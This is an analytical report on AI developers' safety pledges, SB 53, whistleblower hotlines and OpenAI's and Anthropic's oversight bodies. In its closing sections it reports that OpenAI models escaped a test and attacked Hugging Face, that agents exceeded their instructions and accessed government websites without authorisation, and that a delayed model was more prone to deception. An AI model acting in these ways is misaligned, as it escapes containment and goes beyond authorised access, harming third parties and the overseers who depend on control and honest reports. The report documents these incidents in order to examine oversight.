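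The engineer's skipped test might still be too small to matter to investors in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A launch that later harmed thousands of people would matter to them, but an employee deciding whether to speak up beforehand has only the empty log. Neither consumer law nor securities law helps much with a vague promise, because a court is unlikely to find that "we take safety seriously" misled anyone.

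### Whether developers would promise less

If breaking a promise is illegal, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less. The earlier example suggests that SB 53's fines are too small to have much effect. A precise pledge left the developer $1.2 million better off than a vague one when getting caught in a breach cost $20 million, and adding a $1 million fine reduces that advantage to $1.06 million. The vague pledge becomes the better choice only when getting caught costs more than about $28.6 million. An order to give up profits, like the one California is seeking, could easily exceed that, so consumer lawsuits may do more than SB 53 to make developers' pledges vague.

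The Future of Life Institute found, according to KQED, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if they approached certain danger levels. Legal risk may have contributed, but competition would explain the change just as well.

OpenAI's two frameworks suggest a subtler way to limit legal risk. A developer could put modest promises in the document it publishes to comply with the law and more ambitious ones elsewhere. An employee who saw a breach of the ambitious document would have to work out whether it broke the law. The ban on misleading statements limits this tactic because it covers anything a developer tells the public about managing catastrophic risk. A company that publicly claimed to have followed its stricter framework, knowing it had not, would still break the law.

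Some developers may also see advantages in stricter rules. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called in August for the law to go further. One expert suggested this could help the company by hindering competitors and reassuring regulators and investors after the hack.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework covering all ten subjects, but it does little to stop them from lowering their standards. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. On that wording, the engineer's employer could drop the biological test on Wednesday, release the model on Friday and announce the change four weeks later. She might report a breach in good faith and then learn that the company had already changed the rule. Legislators could prevent this by requiring developers to publish a change before relying on it.

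## Do developers keep their pledges when keeping them is costly?

When a pledge starts to hurt a developer's business, the developer can break it, change its meaning without announcing a revision, or publish a new version that drops it. An employee who wants to cite the pledge must argue differently in each case. The most telling evidence comes from promises that a company could keep only by giving up chips, launch dates or a lead over competitors. Little of it exists, and the two broadest reviews of developers' records mostly measure other things.

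### The White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked sixteen companies against the eight commitments of 2023. Fifteen had signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and searched for documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met.

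Wang and colleagues give an average score of 54% in the published conference paper and 53% in the longer preprint. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple came last with 13%, or four indicators, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places with at least 60% each.

The seventh commitment, for example, on research into the risks AI poses to society, has four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company that had published good evidence on the last three but nothing about its trust and safety team would score 75%. The missing point could mean that the company had dismissed the whole team, or that it had doubled the team's size without disclosing it.

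A zero therefore means only that the researchers found no adequate document. The companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A missing report is good evidence that a company broke that commitment, but it may have kept the others without publishing anything about them. The method can also produce scores that are too generous. Wang and colleagues left out leaks and press reports, so a developer could earn the point for safety research by publishing some, however little computing power it gave its safety researchers.

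Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, which had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The average score was 17%, or 8 out of a possible 48 points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all 8 points, and the other eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Palantir, scored zero.

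The score cannot establish whether eleven companies left their weights unguarded. Companies have better reasons to keep quiet about their security than about almost anything else, and the researchers note that some signatories largely don't develop models. Employees would know whether their company had an insider-threat programme, so they could check this pledge even though the public can't.

The study also doesn't show whether the pledges changed what companies did, because a company that tested its models in 2024 might have done so without promising to. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future commitments publish a report, perhaps six months later, on what they did about each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

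### The Seoul deadline

The sixteen Seoul signatories had until the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, to publish a safety framework. Anyone can check whether a framework exists. Ten months after the deadline, METR counted only ten of the sixteen as having published one. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu. It also advised Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework.

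A company that promised a framework by a certain date and has not published one has broken its promise. Writing a framework is easier than delaying a model, so six missing frameworks are a poor sign for the promises in the same text that are harder to keep. The hardest was not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its danger below the company's threshold. Outsiders have no comparable way to check that promise, since each company sets its own threshold and runs most of the tests.

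A plain breach is the easiest for an employee to report, because the pledge's wording and date are fixed. But in this case an employee can tell the public nothing new. Employees can add more when only insiders can see the breach, such as a skipped test or the missing risk tiers behind one of the accusations that OpenAI broke SB 53.

### The July 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine developers for its summer 2026 index. The experts read evidence, collected up to 3 June 2026, on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded every area, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. It keeps individual experts' grades confidential.

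| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

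The grades reflect how safely the experts think a company behaves, not whether it keeps its pledges. A developer that makes no pledges gets a bad grade without having broken any. Anthropic's framework has the best grade, even though the institute criticises the company for weakening a central promise in it.

The panel is not neutral about AI either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel has disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their weights openly and leave customers to add safety controls. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey, so the experts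 had less information about the companies near the bottom of the index.

The index's finding on pledges depends less on anyone's grading, because readers can compare the old and new texts. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain red lines. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The same four companies once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. In both cases, the promise had become an obstacle to something the company wanted, whether a defence contract or a place among the leading developers.

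### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company pledged to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to that problem over four years. Compute means the chips and running time that AI research uses. Product teams need the same chips, so keeping the pledge would leave fewer for them.

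The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded it and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It got its chips through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and when it asked for more between budget meetings, executives routinely refused. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever took part in the failed attempt to remove Altman. Another said the shortage had existed from the start.

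Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 investigation by the New Yorker, put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. Two months later, in the *Letter to OpenAI* from the office of Senator Brian Schatz, a group of senators asked the company how it was dedicating 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it wasn't, what the actual percentage was. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise to devote 20% to safety-related research over multiple years. In a post that NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reproduced, Altman then used the words "as we said last july" to introduce the pledge, which he described as covering "safety efforts across the entire company".

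Altman's post did not quite match OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which was for controlling superintelligent systems. Safety across the company could also include filtering ChatGPT's answers or checking next month's model for bias, which the original announcement described as separate work. The post also made the size of the pledge less clear. The original covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, but a reader of the post could easily think it meant a fifth of all the company's computing power, including what it acquired later. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and has 1,000 by 2027, the original pledge still covers only 20 units, or 2% of the later total.

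OpenAI has a fair point that work outside the Superalignment team could count towards the pledge. Its announcement called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but added that many teams would contribute. The timetable was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Under the last schedule, even the share the New Yorker reported would not break the pledge until July 2027. But it is hard to see why a company that meant to keep the pledge would repeatedly refuse chips to the team it had created for the purpose, then close the team with three years to go.

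OpenAI probably revised its pledge quietly. It never announced a change, and it described a broader pledge as though that had been the promise all along. The available reports can't show whether OpenAI also broke the original pledge, because it has published no figures on how it divided its computing power.

In early 2024, a researcher on the team would have had trouble using the pledge to support a complaint. A manager could answer that other teams' work counted, or that most of the chips would arrive in the final year. In the earlier worked example, a precise pledge raised the employee's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.45, above the 0.4 needed to make speaking up worthwhile, so the employee spoke up. If the company's new reading of the pledge lowers that chance to 0.35, speaking up has an expected benefit of $175,000 and an expected cost of $200,000, so the employee stays silent. The people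 who talked to Kahn spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, their vested shares or both.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public promise not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. The policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to stop until they were.

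Anthropic kept its promise at least once. Its policy required a set of protections called ASL-3, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers, for any model that could help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic switched these protections on in May 2025. It says the policy pushed it to develop better filters and that the cost was reasonable, so this example shows a developer keeping a promise that was only moderately expensive.

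Anthropic relaxed part of its ASL-3 security standard shortly before first using it. The standard had required protection against every kind of insider threat except highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also excluded other sophisticated insiders and anyone else a state had compromised. Claude Opus 4 became the first Anthropic model to trigger the protections that month, according to TIME reporting cited in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. The company reasoned that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a released model than by stealing one, and that few employees could steal one anyway. This may well be right, but the argument would have been more persuasive a year earlier. Anthropic published the change and called it a minor revision to a footnote.

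The promise to pause also had an exception in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces how the exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, a much more ordinary event. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes eleven notable changes made that October but does not mention the wider exception. It says the update maintained the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

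Anthropic openly dropped the promise to pause in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its safety policy. Some of the safeguards it had promised, including security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done little about AI safety, and that the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. It also argued that if it stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported.

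The timing suggests that the old promise was about to become hard to keep. Once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic had to produce a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, the new policy removed both the threshold and the requirement for a written case. Anthropic still published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5, and the new policy requires broader risk reports every three to six months. It therefore kept much of the substance, but dropped the rule that a model could not go ahead until the company had shown the risk to be acceptable.

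Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors made no similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct that impression. They were unhappy with the change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. A company that still promises to pause but doesn't want to has a reason to decide that its models are always just below the threshold. The Future of Life Institute disagrees and wants Anthropic to restore the commitment.

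Anthropic was more honest about abandoning its promise than OpenAI was about its pledge of computing power, and outsiders could debate Anthropic's decision the same day. But a promise gives the public little protection if the company drops it as soon as it expects to have to keep it.

When a developer announces a revision to its policy, employees can tell which commitments still apply. An Anthropic employee who thinks a new model is too dangerous to release can no longer claim a breach of the old commitment, but the changelog at least helps them avoid reporting a violation of a rule that no longer exists. They can also cite other promises in the new policy. A late risk report or the removal of the ASL-3 protections would be an obvious breach.

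The parts of the new policy that could still force a delay are much harder for an employee to use, because showing a breach would require knowing what was happening inside OpenAI and Google. Anthropic promises to hold back an extremely capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It also promises to match its competitors' safety if there is strong evidence that all those with such models can make that argument.

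Since July 2026, Anthropic has guaranteed its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 staff, rather than to everyone with ordinary clearance. Staff with ordinary clearance now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of the information as reasons. If a concern depends on a redacted passage, fewer people can now raise it, and an anonymous reporter is easier to identify.

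### Google DeepMind's pause and xAI's thresholds

Google DeepMind adopted a safety framework within months of Anthropic's first. The Future of Life Institute says Google DeepMind is one of four companies that have weakened their promises to pause, and wants it to reverse the "backsliding". The company has also extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue goals of their own, and models that only its staff use. A framework can therefore cover more dangers than before while committing the company to less when one appears.

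The experts couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind has the power to stop a release without the agreement of its top executives. This would be a problem even if the old pledge were intact, because an employee reporting that a model has crossed a red line might have to go to the people who want to launch it.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is an example of a pledge that is easy to keep because it requires so little. It has published a framework with thresholds, but the institute found no procedure linking them to decisions about release, which makes them "effectively non-binding". Suppose an engineer there finds that a model has passed one of the thresholds and the company releases it anyway. The engineer has a good reason to worry but may have no broken promise to report. Anthropic and Google DeepMind attract more criticism for changing their promises partly because they made stronger ones in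 the first place.

### What would settle the question

A record of broken and revised pledges can't show how often developers keep them. Staff who are refused promised chips may complain to a journalist, but those who get them have no reason to. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company delayed a launch to finish a safety test or to fix a bug. If keeping a pledge was expensive for a developer in ten cases and it kept its word in eight, the public might hear only about the other two.

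Better evidence would start with a list of the times when a pledge conflicted with something the company wanted. For each one, an independent auditor would need to know the pledge's wording at the time, what the company would have given up by keeping it, and what the company decided. Anthropic's annual procedural review is too narrow to provide this evidence, because a reviewer could confirm that the right executives had signed a risk report on time without asking whether the company had rewritten a threshold to avoid a delay.

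Anthropic's internal drafts could show how much the expected cost mattered when it dropped the researcher threshold in February 2026. If the company made that decision long before it tested Opus 4.6, the timing was mostly a coincidence, but if it decided after seeing the test results, the critics have a much stronger case. Anthropic's behavior in a future test would be more convincing than the drafts. Its current policy requires it to wait for a strong safety argument if it is clearly ahead with an extremely capable model, and a delay of several months in that situation would be good evidence that it keeps expensive promises.

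OpenAI could answer the question about its computing power with a single table showing how much it had secured by July 2023 and how much of that it has since used each quarter on controlling superintelligent systems, with other safety work listed separately. An auditor could check the figures without publishing anything about how the models work. The pledge's four-year period ends in July 2027.

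## Do hotlines and safety committees act on what they are told?

An employee who reports a broken pledge depends on others to read the report, check it and change the company's plans if the report is right. AI developers disclose very little about how often this happens. Hotlines in other industries have a longer record, some of which researchers have studied.

### A test of corporate hotlines

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to give staff an anonymous way to report accounting problems. A company could nominally comply by setting up a phone line that nobody answers. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested how many hotlines work by sending four messages to each of nearly 250 American companies, randomly sampled from the S&P 500 and an index of mid-sized firms.

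The messages read like notes from a worried employee. In one, the writer feared it might be improper to let a city council member use the company's car park for his child's school, because the council member could influence later zoning decisions. Another described a department that was holding back invoices. The other two raised harassment and discrimination. Soltes spread the messages over two months and gave each company two weeks to answer.

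More than 90% of the companies answered in time, which counts against the suspicion that most hotlines exist only to protect employers from lawsuits. But one in five had at least one fault that made reporting harder, such as a disconnected phone line, a dead web page or an email address that bounced. One company's anonymous email channel accepted messages only from accounts that identified the sender. At another, an employee told the caller it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report.

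Some of the quick answers were also questionable. On the car park, 46 companies gave a definite ruling without asking for more details. Of these, 52% saw no problem and 47% said it would be wrong to go ahead. On the invoices, about 18% of replies signed by a named person treated the matter as serious, compared with 4% of the rest. People may think harder about an answer they sign, or companies that care more about such questions may be more likely to assign a named person to them.

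Thirteen percent of the companies discouraged anonymous reports, usually by urging callers to identify themselves. Companies with more regulatory violations did this more often. The likelihood was about 10% for a company with one recent violation and 17% for one with three. A company with several violations may want callers' names because they make an investigation faster, but its staff probably have more reason to fear giving them.

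Soltes tested only companies' first replies. The messages asked for advice about possible wrongdoing, and Soltes never sent the extra details that many companies requested, so the study can't show whether they would have investigated properly. Companies can take reports without investigating them adequately. At ADT, a home security company, the hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year, but according to the company's forensic audit manager, nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. More than seven calls over two years pointed to a single theft scheme, which cost the company over $100,000. The manager estimated that acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

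The sample also included only larger companies, which tend to have more compliance staff. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), the published version of the study, reports the same main results, with about 10% of companies failing to answer in time.

A researcher could already run part of this test on AI developers by checking that their reporting pages load and that someone replies. OpenAI and Meta both have public web addresses for their reporting lines, according to the Future of Life Institute's review of eight developers' policies. A failure would be informative, although passing would not prove that either company handles reports well.

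### Why more reports can be a good sign

AIWI warns against reading too much into a low number of reports, citing *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020). Companies with more reports should later face more lawsuits and fines if reports mainly reflect how many problems a company has, but fewer if reports mainly help managers fix problems early.

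Using data from NAVEX, the world's largest provider of such systems, Stubben and Welch found the second pattern.

The effect was modest but worth having. The study's 2018 draft covered just over 900 companies. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two researchers' post about that draft, compares companies one standard deviation apart in their use of hotlines, a large but not extreme difference. Over the next three years, the heavier user had 6.9% fewer major lawsuits pending and paid 20.4% less in settlements, so a company that would otherwise have paid $10 million would pay about $8 million. In the first year alone, the reductions were 3.9% and 8.9%.

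They found no evidence that busy hotlines lead to more complaints to regulators. This should reassure managers who worry that inviting complaints will encourage staff to take them outside the company. Companies whose accounts showed signs of manipulation used their hotlines less. This could mean that hotlines deter manipulation, or that managers who manipulate accounts avoid promoting a hotline.

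The main result is subject to the same uncertainty about cause and effect. Even Radical Compliance's *Holy Grail* (2018) concedes this, although the article is enthusiastic and NAVEX had paid its writer to produce a related paper. Stubben and Welch also had no access to the text of the reports, so they couldn't compare trivial complaints with serious ones.

The subjects of the reports also make the result hard to apply to AI. Human resources issues, such as harassment or discrimination, made up 54.9% of reports, business integrity issues, including bribery, 15.7%, and workplace safety 8.1%. Accounting, the subject Congress had in mind when it required these channels, made up 0.7%. A hotline can reduce employment lawsuits without helping a company identify a dangerous model, and a skipped biological test might never lead to a lawsuit.

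A lack of reports may mean that staff are keeping problems to themselves. ASIC (2025), Australia's corporate regulator, surveyed 134 companies about the reports of misconduct they received in the year to June 2025. Thirty of them, or 22%, had received none, including six with more than 2,500 employees. ASIC accepts that a company may have no reports because managers resolve problems early or because little goes wrong. But among companies with at least 5,000 employees, those with a dedicated web page for reports received a median of 0.45 per 100 employees, compared with 0.25 at those without one. A web page doesn't cause misconduct, so at least some of the difference is probably due to problems that staff at the other companies didn't report.

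### The figures that AI developers do not publish

To do a basic check on a hotline, an outsider needs to know how many reports it receives, what share investigators confirm, and how long cases take. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) gives these figures for 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees, and ASIC gives them for its Australian sample. The comparison is rough because the companies in ASIC's survey supplied their own numbers and the two sources define a report differently.

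| Measure | NAVEX clients, 2025 | Australian companies, year to June 2025 | Major AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 (median) | 0.22 (median) | Not published |
| Share that investigators confirmed | 44% (median) | 24% (average, eligible reports only) | Not published |
| Days to close a case | 28 (median) | 49 (average) | Not published |

The last column reflects AIWI's finding that none of the major AI companies publishes data on how well its reporting system works. Anthropic, at least, could probably do so easily, because it routes anonymous reports through NAVEX, which already calculates these measures for its benchmark.

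Investigators may lack evidence for a claim that is true, so a low rate of confirmation doesn't mean that most staff are lying or mistaken. At clients of NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, investigators confirmed 83% of reports about an imminent threat to people, animals or property but only 16% of those about retaliation. The median time to close a case rose from 21 days to 28 in a year. NAVEX suggests that more complicated cases and staff cuts may have contributed.

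If a developer published only the total number of hotline reports, readers could not tell whether anyone had reported an unsafe model. A developer with 4,000 employees would receive 66 reports a year at the NAVEX median and about nine at the Australian median. If the 66 followed the pattern that Stubben and Welch found, about 36 would concern human resources. About five would concern dangerous models if staff raised them as often as other companies' staff raise workplace safety. The developer would need to list AI safety reports separately, and perhaps combine several years so that nobody could work out who had reported what.

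### What developers say about their own channels

Without these figures, outsiders have mostly had to rely on what companies tell them. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all chose the strongest available answer about who can open an investigation. Each said that the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval.

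xAI's answer would have been more convincing if it had not told the Future of Life Institute something quite different in July.

| Question to xAI | July 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does management have to approve an investigation? | Yes | No |
| Can staff report anonymously? | No | Yes, but the policy specifies no technical safeguards |
| What can staff report? | Lawbreaking, safety concerns, pressure to compromise safety, and misleading statements | Lawbreaking |
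| Which kinds of retaliation does the policy expressly forbid? | Five, including dismissal and legal action | None of those listed |

xAI may have rewritten its policy between the surveys, improving it in two respects and weakening it in two others. It is also possible that different people filled in the two forms and read the questions differently. Outsiders can't tell because xAI keeps the policy private.

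A public policy lets outsiders check a company's claims about how it protects staff. When asked whether it protects staff who go to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups after internal channels fail, OpenAI chose "full" protection, but added a note that mentioned only government agencies. Its public policy treats unauthorised disclosures to the media as misconduct, so the answer overstated the protection.

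Google DeepMind was the only company to claim a full set of deadlines. It said that it acknowledges a report within seven days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that staff may go to regulators if it misses a deadline. The survey didn't ask how often Google DeepMind meets these deadlines. OpenAI and xAI said they had no specific timelines, though OpenAI has since added some for misconduct cases. None of the companies reported a standing agreement with independent AI safety consultants, who could help investigators judge a technical claim that their own colleagues dispute.

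Employees' views would be a useful check on these answers, but there is little evidence of what they think. AIWI says its research suggests that AI employees suspect a report would achieve nothing, or might be a trap that would make their working lives harder. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, and people who talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers are likely to be warier than their colleagues. Still, if even a few members of a small testing team feel this way, the report their company most needs could go unmade, even if its hotline is well designed.

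In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median score for risk governance, which includes oversight and risk culture, was 20%. A company that copied the best practice already in use on each governance criterion would have scored 75%.

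These grades may not reflect whether staff can speak up. Stelling and colleagues graded frameworks, so they may have missed protections that a developer puts in a separate reporting policy, as OpenAI does. They also gave credit for stated commitments, whether or not the company carries them out. A developer could therefore raise its score by copying its reporting policy into its framework, without changing anything for its employees.

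### What the safety committees can see and stop

A hotline can pass on a warning, but someone else usually decides whether to hold a model back. At OpenAI and Anthropic, four bodies have some part in that decision. A useful body would be independent of the people who want to launch the model, well informed about it, and able to stop its release.

| Body | Who belongs to it | Main source of information | What it can stop |
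|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Staff whom the company's leaders appoint | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | Nothing by itself, because it advises leaders who make the decision |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Board members | Briefings from company leaders, and further information on request | A model's release |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | A senior executive | Test results, risk reports and staff complaints | A release, as one of two people who decide |
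| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake in the company | Risk reports and outside reviews that it requests | Nothing directly, though it helps choose the board |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to act. Altman was a member when the company created it in May 2024 but left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In October 2025, as part of its corporate restructuring, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's safety thresholds. This matters because a threshold may be too lenient or may not cover a newly discovered danger.

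The committee's weakness is that its members are part-time directors who rely heavily on what OpenAI's staff show them. If the summary for Friday's launch lists a biological test as passed, they have no obvious reason to ask whether the result came from last year's model. An engineer's report about the empty test log would give them a reason, but under the current reporting policy Compliance decides whether to pass it on to them.

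The public also has little evidence of how the committee uses its power. In a November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes first, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee could publish the numbers of releases it reviews and delays each year, which would reveal nothing about the models. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether it approves everything or settles problems quietly before they become public.

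Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group see the test results themselves, so they are better placed to notice a missing one. But the group answers to the leaders who appoint it, and OpenAI can cite the group's findings in disputes over what the rules require, as it did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has similar access and more authority. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive responsible for risk. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median score was zero. Anthropic earned its score by describing the job in detail, which doesn't make the officer independent. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. A founder has the standing to argue with the chief executive, which a junior compliance officer might lack, but also has a lot invested in the company's success.

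The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust own no Anthropic shares, so they are more independent than the officer. The Trust can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, which gives it considerable influence over several years but very little over a launch that is days away. Its right to request an outside review of a risk report may help more, if the report mentions the problem or someone tells the trustees about it.

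Many developers also lack an internal check that companies in other industries consider routine. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors, who check whether other departments follow the company's rules. An auditor who compared test logs with release reports could find the engineer's missing test without anyone having to complain about a colleague.

### Two warnings that did not change the decision

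In June 2024 Microsoft first denied Kokotajlo's account of how it had tested Bing in India, but its spokesman soon confirmed that the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI had not reviewed the tests beforehand. The spokesman said the tests were small and used an early version of the model that became GPT-4. Kokotajlo also claimed that the board found out about the tests and did nothing to stop a wider release. That claim is less certain, because he was repeating what colleagues had told him and neither company has published the board's records.

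The second case involved a ChatGPT user. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged an account whose owner had described scenes of gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported the following February that about a dozen employees had discussed the account, and that some had urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, though OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

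OpenAI said the activity had not met its standard for contacting the police, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Such a standard helps avoid sending armed officers to the homes of the many people who write about violence without planning any, such as novelists and unhappy teenagers. OpenAI later changed its criteria and said it would refer the same account to the police under the new ones. This supports the employees who had wanted to call the police, although OpenAI already knew about the killings when it reached that view.

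A better hotline would probably have made no difference in the Tumbler Ridge case. The staff's warning reached people who could act on it, and those people considered it and decided not to. The employees had no second body that could reconsider the decision. The Safety Advisory Group was not an obvious choice, since it reviews models and their safeguards, not individual users.

### OpenAI closes one safety team and delays a model

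In August 2026, OpenAI closed its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of its models and developed ways to reduce them. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, citing the Financial Times, says the decision came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. The company moved the team's duties to existing groups, with separate groups for cybersecurity and biological risks. It had already disbanded two related teams, which worked on readiness for very advanced AI and on keeping the company to its mission.

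Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company's technical progress required "more robust" safeguards and that the change would bring safety, security and research closer together. He may be right that this would help, since a biologist who works beside the people training a model could notice a problem weeks before a separate team received the finished version. But that biologist might also have a manager who cares most about the launch date. Spreading the work across several groups could also make it harder for anyone to notice that both the biological and the cybersecurity tests are running late.

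Since the closure, the Safety Advisory Group and the board still have the same powers, but they now depend on several teams for the evidence they need to use them. One person anonymously told the Financial Times that there was "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff about the company's focus, but that is weak evidence of how well the new arrangement works.

A stronger test came on 28 September, when OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns its researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that the model did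 badly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier ones and had been due for release in October. Jackson describes the release as scrapped, while the Associated Press calls it a delay.

OpenAI's decision to give up the planned launch of a leading model is the best public example of an AI developer acting on its own researchers' warnings. It made the decision while competing with Anthropic and preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at about $1 trillion. The decision also came after OpenAI closed its Preparedness team, so the reorganisation had not left its safety staff powerless.

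However, the decision to delay the release was easier than it would have been a year earlier. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions would have been embarrassing as well as risky. The delay therefore can't show how OpenAI would respond to a similar warning without outside scrutiny.

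The case also does not show that the committees work. The Associated Press does not identify who made the decision, and OpenAI's public explanation came from Jain, who manages safety staff. The researchers may have raised their concerns with managers, as OpenAI asks employees to do first. They also had test results to support their concerns, whereas an engineer who finds an empty log has no result to show and may have to persuade people who would rather assume that the test would have gone well.

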